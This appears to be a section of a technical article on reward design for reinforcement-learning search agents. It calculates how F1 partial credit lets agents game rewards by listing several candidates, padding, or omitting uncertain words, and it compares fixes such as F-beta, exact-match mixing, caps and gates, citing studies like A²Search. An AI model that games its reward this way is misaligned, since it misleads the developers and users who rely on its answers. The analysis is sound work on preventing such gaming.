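A model judge adds a call to a second model for every rollout. A developer who prefers to keep counting words can instead change the formula by weighting precision more heavily, mixing in exact match, capping partial credit or setting the reward to zero below a minimum score. The table compares these options for an agent with three equally likely candidate names (own calculations). As before, the names are equally long, share no words and are separated only by commas.

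| Reward | One name | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| F-beta with β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Precision alone (β = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ¼ exact match + ¾ F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| ½ exact match + ½ F1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| F1, partial credit capped at 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| F1, nothing below 0.7 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

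### F-beta

F-beta is a family of scores that includes F1. With IN, PN and RN again standing for the shared words, the words in the answer and the words in the reference, the formula is:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × IN / (PN + β² × RN)

The Fβ score equals F1 at β = 1. Smaller values of β give precision more weight, and at β = 0 the score is precision alone.

A two-name list that includes the reference scores (1 + β²) / (2 + β²), which is 0.67 at β = 1, 0.56 at β = 0.5 and 0.50 at β = 0. Comparing the list with the first name alone gives the condition for adding a second:

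p2 > p1 / (1 + β²)

Adding the second name therefore raises the expected score only if that name is more than half as likely as the first under F1, or more than 0.8 times as likely at β = 0.5. At β = 0 it would have to be more likely than the first, which is impossible. With candidates at 0.4 and 0.3, listing both raises the expected score under F1 but lowers it from 0.40 to 0.39 at β = 0.5. Longer lists of nearly equal candidates still raise the expected score at β = 0.5, but never to more than 1.25 times that of the best single name, compared with twice under F1.

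Precision weighting also discourages padding. In the earlier birthplace example, an agent that was right about the city 40% of the time gained under F1 by adding "Illinois". At β = 0.5, adding the state lowers its score slightly, from 0.38 to 0.37 (own calculations).

The drawback is that the agent can gain by leaving out part of the answer. Suppose it knows that the author's surname is Shelley but isn't sure of the first name. A full name with the wrong first name scores 0.5 at any β. The surname alone scores 0.67 under F1, 0.83 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 0. Giving only the surname has the higher expected score when the probability of the likeliest first name is below 1 / (1 + 2β²). This threshold is one third under F1 and two thirds at β = 0.5. At β = 0, any doubt about the first name favors giving only the surname, and even an agent that is sure of the full name gains nothing by writing it,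 because any one correct word already scores 1.

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another training method, LongRLVR, which uses F-beta to compare the document chunks a model selects with the chunks it should have selected. This reward scores the choice of evidence, so it doesn't show how F-beta would affect the wording of final answers.

### Mixing exact match with F1

A mixture gives exact match a weight w and F1 the rest:

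Reward = w × EM + (1 − w) × F1

A correct name on its own still earns 1, since it gets full marks for both F1 and exact match. A two-name list gets nothing for exact match, so its reward falls from 2/3 to (1 − w) × 2/3. Even if both names are equally likely, the list has no advantage over one name once w reaches one quarter.

The weight needed to remove the advantage of listing several candidates increases with the length of the list. For k equally likely names, it is (k − 1) / 2k, which is 1/3 for three names and 0.45 for ten. At a weight of one quarter, listing three equally likely names still scores 1.125 times as much as giving one. The required weight approaches one half as the list grows but never reaches it, so a weight of one half removes the gain from any list of candidates that share no words (own calculations).

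This also lowers the reward for a correct answer with extra words. At a weight of one half, "Mary Shelley wrote the novel Frankenstein" scores 0.29 instead of 0.57, and "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" scores 0.40 instead of 0.80.

Under GRPO, the mixture has less effect on hard questions. If no rollout in a group is an exact match, the mixture multiplies every reward by (1 − w), which leaves the advantages the same as under plain F1. In the earlier group of eight, if one rollout besides the hedge is an exact match and the other six are wrong, setting w to 0.5 lowers the hedge's advantage from 1.16 to 0.47 (own calculations).

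Partial credit may have taught the 0.8B agents of Jayadas and colleagues to finish their answers. This also favors a mixture, which would keep that feedback and become stricter as exact matches became more common. F-beta and capped F1 don't reduce the advantage of a single hedged answer in a group of failed ones either.

AgentFly's F1 reward function already calculates both scores needed to mix F1 with exact match, but it uses only F1 as the reward and just reports exact match. The documentation for a second function, meant for agents that have to use a tool, lists a reward of 0.1 for an incorrect answer and 1 for a correct one. The code instead returns plain F1 if the agent has made enough tool calls, so a developer who relied on the documentation would expect all-or-nothing scoring and get partial credit.

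### Caps and minimum scores

Suppose a developer sets the reward to 1 for an exact match and caps it at 0.5 for any other answer. The cap removes the gain from listing two names, which would otherwise score 0.67 when one is correct. It doesn't affect three-name lists, which already score 0.5 when one is correct, so listing three equally likely names still has 1.5 times the expected reward of guessing one. Adding a third name to a two-name list also no longer lowers the score.

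A lower cap only moves the problem to longer lists. At a cap of 0.2, a list can grow to nine names before adding more lowers its reward further. A list of nine equally likely names then earns 1.8 times as much as a single name (own calculations). Mixing in exact match works better because it reduces the reward for every list by the same proportion.

With a minimum score, the reward equals F1 if F1 reaches a set level and is 0 otherwise. At a minimum of 0.7, a list of two equally long names gets 0. If the names differ in length, the list can reach 0.7 only when the correct name is clearly the longer one, so the agent would do better to give the longer name alone. A list that gets 0 also has no advantage under GRPO when every other rollout fails, which none of the other changes to F1 achieves.

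But a minimum score makes hedging more attractive when the candidates share most of their words. Take the earlier agent that knows the day and month but considers 1909 and 1911 equally likely (own calculations):

| Answer | F1 | F-beta, β = 0.5 | ½ exact match + ½ F1 | Nothing below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 1911 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| June 16, 1911, 1909 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
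| June 16, 1911 or 1909 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| June 16 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The minimum score reduces the 0.67 for a date with the wrong year to 0 but leaves the score for listing both years unchanged. The gain from listing both therefore grows from 0.02 to 0.36, and the agent still gains if it writes "or" between the years. Committing to one year is the better choice only if the agent is at least 86% sure of it.

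F-beta has a different weakness here, since it favors leaving out the year. Of these rules, only the mixture favors a complete date with one year, and an exact-match weight of 0.05 would be enough for this question.

Raising the minimum F1 to 0.9 would rule out the two-year answer, but a complete answer with one extra word would pass only if the reference had at least five words. For most short factual answers, this amounts to requiring an exact match, and a weak agent would lose nearly all the partial credit that might have helped it learn.

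### The yes/no rule in HotpotQA's scorer

A gate can also apply only to the questions where hedging is easiest, such as yes/no questions, where "yes, no" covers every possible answer. Plain F1 gives that response 0.67 whether the reference is "yes" or "no", so an agent that doesn't know the answer scores higher by writing both words than by guessing, which earns 0.5 on average. The SQuAD script has no rule against this.

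HotpotQA's official scorer does. PyTerrier, a software library for search experiments, includes a version of its F1 function and credits the original script. Before counting words, the function makes two checks:

1. If the normalized answer is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and differs from the reference, the score is 0.
2. If the normalized reference is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and differs from the answer, the score is 0.

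Both checks also appear in *hotpot evaluate plus*, a variant of the scorer. The second check stops the hedge. "Yes no" is not on the list of three special answers, so it passes the first check, but it differs from a reference of "yes" and gets 0. The first check handles the reverse case, where an answer of "no" accidentally matches a word in a reference such as the film title "No Country for Old Men" and would otherwise score 0.33.

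The rule treats padding the same way. "Yes, both are American" gets 0 against "yes", compared with 0.4 under plain F1. This strictness does little harm on yes/no questions, because an agent can easily learn to write one word. AgentFly uses the same rule for yes/no questions.

The rule doesn't cover questions that offer two named options, which have the same problem. If a question asks which of two films came out first, the agent can copy both titles from the question. If the titles are equally long and share no words, this answer scores 0.67 without the agent searching. A developer could extend the gate by requiring an exact match whenever the question names the options, or by giving 0 to any answer that contains both.

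### Gates on the rest of the reward

Many search agents get rewards for more than the answer, and developers often use the answer's score to decide when those other rewards apply. Gating rewards this way can change the incentive to pad or hedge, even if the answer still earns ordinary F1.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, wanted agents to search less. In their preliminary experiments, a fixed penalty for each search led the agent to avoid searches it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250. SAAS therefore begins with F1 alone and adds a search penalty once validation scores stop improving. The penalty applies only to answers with an F1 of exactly 1:

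Reward = F1 − search penalty (only if F1 = 1)

The penalty depends on how well the agent can currently answer without searching. If enough rollouts without search get the answer right, every search receives the same fixed penalty. If only rollouts with search succeed, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout. If the rollouts don't show whether search is needed, there is no penalty.

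This gate exempts wrong answers from the search penalty, so an agent that is still learning to search has no reason to stop. But it also exempts answers that are almost right. Adding one wrong word to a correct two-word answer lowers F1 by 0.20, so if the search penalty is larger than that, the padded answer earns more than the exact one after the same searches. A comma-separated pair of names earns more than the correct name alone if the penalty exceeds one third (own calculations).

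An agent can earn more reward by avoiding the penalty through fewer searches, which is the behavior Tang and colleagues measured. Their 7B agent averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy, compared with 1.25 searches and 42.9% for Search-R1. Neither number measures answer length. Subtracting the penalty from any answer with an F1 above zero would remove the incentive to pad, but it might also discourage agents from searching when their answers are only partly right.

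In *GRASP*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026) add two safeguards to an F1 reward. Their 3B search agent writes its answer between tags. If it writes several tagged answers, the program scores only the last. If it writes more than ten opening or closing answer tags, the program also caps the answer's reward at 0.25. Gandhi and colleagues added the cap to stop the agent from submitting many candidates in one rollout, but they don't say whether an agent had tried this.

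Scoring only the last answer already removes most of the benefit of repeating answer tags. Neither safeguard affects several names inside one pair of tags, so "Mary Shelley, Percy Shelley" still gets the same F1 score.

GRASP also gives a bonus for using fewer turns, but only when F1 is above 0.5. A two-name list containing the reference scores 0.67 and qualifies, while a three-name list scores 0.5 and doesn't. The bonus is small, adding 0.015 when the agent answers after eight tool calls, which is typical late in training. Adding a second name then raises the expected reward if that name is more than 0.49 times as likely to be correct as the first, compared with 0.5 without the bonus. If the agent answers on the fourth turn, the threshold is 0.44 (own calculations).

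Gandhi and colleagues tested GRASP's agent without some of its tools, but they did not vary the cap. The final scores give only a rough idea of how much partial credit the agent collected. On HotpotQA, its F1 score exceeded its exact-match score by 0.13, compared with 0.11 for the GRPO version of Search-R1, which was trained with exact match. The gap was 0.08 for both agents on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, it was 0.10 for GRASP's agent and 0.08 for Search-R1 (own calculations). If GRASP's agent hedged inside its answer tags, it didn't do so often enough to open a large gap between the two scores.

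### Two experiments outside search

An experiment with chemistry tools gives clearer evidence of what a precision term can do. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to answer questions by calling programs that look up compounds or calculate their properties. The test questions needed an average of 3.15 calls. One reward measured only recall, the share of required calls that the agent made with the right arguments. Another used F1 over the same calls, so unnecessary calls lowered the score.

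| Reward | Calls per question | Recall of tools (%) | Precision of tools (%) | Ended without an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 98.25 | 19.70 | 97.0 |
| F1 | 3.06 | 89.98 | 94.33 | 0 |

Under the recall reward, the agent called nearly everything, repeated about half of its calls and usually ran out of its allowance before it could answer. Two other rewards that included F1 also kept the number of calls close to 3.15. Dariani and colleagues conclude that one precision term is enough to stop the excess calls.

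The result fits the rule for adding words. With an F1 of about 0.92, an extra call is worth making only if it has at least a 46% chance of being required, and most available tools are far less likely than that to be required. A search agent that expects an F1 of 0.3 on a hard question has a cut-off of 15%, so plain F1 would restrain its answers much less. The chemistry agent shows that F1 can stop indiscriminate listing, but it was too accurate to test the cases where F1 favors a short list.

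LongTraceRL tests a gate with models that read about 128,000 tokens of documents and answer a question whose solution passes through several people, places or events. A judge decides whether the answer is correct, and a second reward measures how many of those people, places or events the response mentions. Lin and colleagues were concerned that a model could raise this reward by listing names from the documents, so the gate gives it only when the final answer is correct.

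Lin and colleagues also trained a 4B model without this gate. Its average score on five tests was 57.1, compared with 59.0 for the gated version and 53.3 before training. The gated version did worse on one test, LongBench v2 (44.1 against 45.5). Lin and colleagues think the ungated reward pushed the model toward listing names, but they didn't count how often it did so. Their training curves don't fit this explanation well, because the ungated model scored lower on the reward for mentioning the right names, and a model that listed every name it saw should have scored higher. It is more certain that rewarding mentions in wrong answers made the model somewhat less accurate. Ungated extra rewards had a similar effect on the parallel-search agent of Liu, Mao and colleagues.

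### When a question has several answers

A strict gate treats the reference as the only right answer. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) checked how often other answers are also correct. They had five trained search agents attempt 49,938 training questions 16 times each and collected the answers that differed from the reference. Four language models then judged whether the evidence in each rollout supported its answer. Zhang and colleagues kept an answer if at least three of the four agreed.

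They found at least one alternative answer for 19.0% of the questions, and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue. One question is which country a prince's mother came from. The reference answer is "Germany", but she belonged to the royal house of Württemberg, which only later became part of Germany. Exact match gives 0 to both "Württemberg" and "Germany, Württemberg", so it trains the agent to guess which answer the dataset lists.

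Zhang and colleagues added the alternatives to the references and trained A²Search to give several answers where appropriate. They calculated F1 over whole answers instead of words. An answer counts as a hit only if it exactly matches a reference or one of its listed variants, so a date with the wrong year earns no partial credit. With at least one hit, the reward is:

Reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × answer-level F1

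A well-formatted response without a hit earns 0.1. If a question has two references, giving both earns 1 and giving only one earns 0.87.

The same formula rewards hedging when a question has one reference answer. Listing the right answer with a wrong one earns 0.87, so adding a second candidate raises the expected reward if it is more than 0.17 times as likely as the first. Listing ten equally likely candidates, one of them correct, earns 0.67, while picking one earns 0.19 on average (own calculations). The exact-match requirement applies to each listed answer but does not limit how many the agent can list, and the 0.6 awarded for any hit works much like cover match.

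A²Search is a rare case where the extent of answer listing is known, because Zhang and colleagues counted the answers their agents gave. The table compares how often the 7B agent gave more than one answer with the share of questions for which the same checking procedure had found an alternative answer.

| Test set | More than one answer (%) | Questions with a verified alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|
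| MuSiQue | 47.1 | 19.7 |
| HotpotQA | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| Bamboogle | 13.6 | 8.0 |

The agent gave several answers about twice as often as the procedure found several answers. On MuSiQue, 6.9% of its responses had more than three answers. Given the overall average of 2.26 answers per response, these would have contained about 11 each (own calculation).

Zhang and colleagues interpret the long lists on MuSiQue as a response to ambiguity. Their strict check may explain part of the gap. Judging by the human reviews they report, accepting an answer with one vote instead of three would have roughly doubled the number of valid alternatives, but more than a third of the accepted answers would have been invalid (own calculation). The table may therefore understate how many questions are ambiguous.

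Uncertainty explains the difference between AmbigQA and MuSiQue better than the number of reference answers does. The 7B agent gave an average of 1.45 answers per question on AmbigQA, where questions have an average of 2.1 reference answers, but 2.26 on MuSiQue, where each question has only one. It got far fewer MuSiQue questions right, and the reward favors longer lists when the agent is unsure. The 3B agent, trained with the same reward, listed fewer answers, with an average of 1.40 on MuSiQue and never more than three.

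The improvement in test scores has the same two possible causes. The 7B agent averaged 48.4 on the four sets in the table, compared with 44.4 for an agent trained on the same questions with only the original references. The tests also use only the original references, so a valid alternative counts as wrong. Listing several answers raised the score by making it more likely that the reference was among them, which hedging does too. The AmbigQA result is better evidence that the agent learned to handle ambiguity, because the extra answers can be correct there. A²Search scored 48.1 on AmbigQA, and the comparison agent scored 44.6.

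A developer could limit the hedging by moving the gate to the whole set of answers, giving half of the reward for naming exactly the reference set and half for answer-level F1. Answering with both "Germany" and "Württemberg" would earn 1 if both were references, and adding a guess to a single correct answer would no longer help. But if the checking procedure had missed "Württemberg", the same response would earn 0.33, compared with 0.87 under the A²Search reward.
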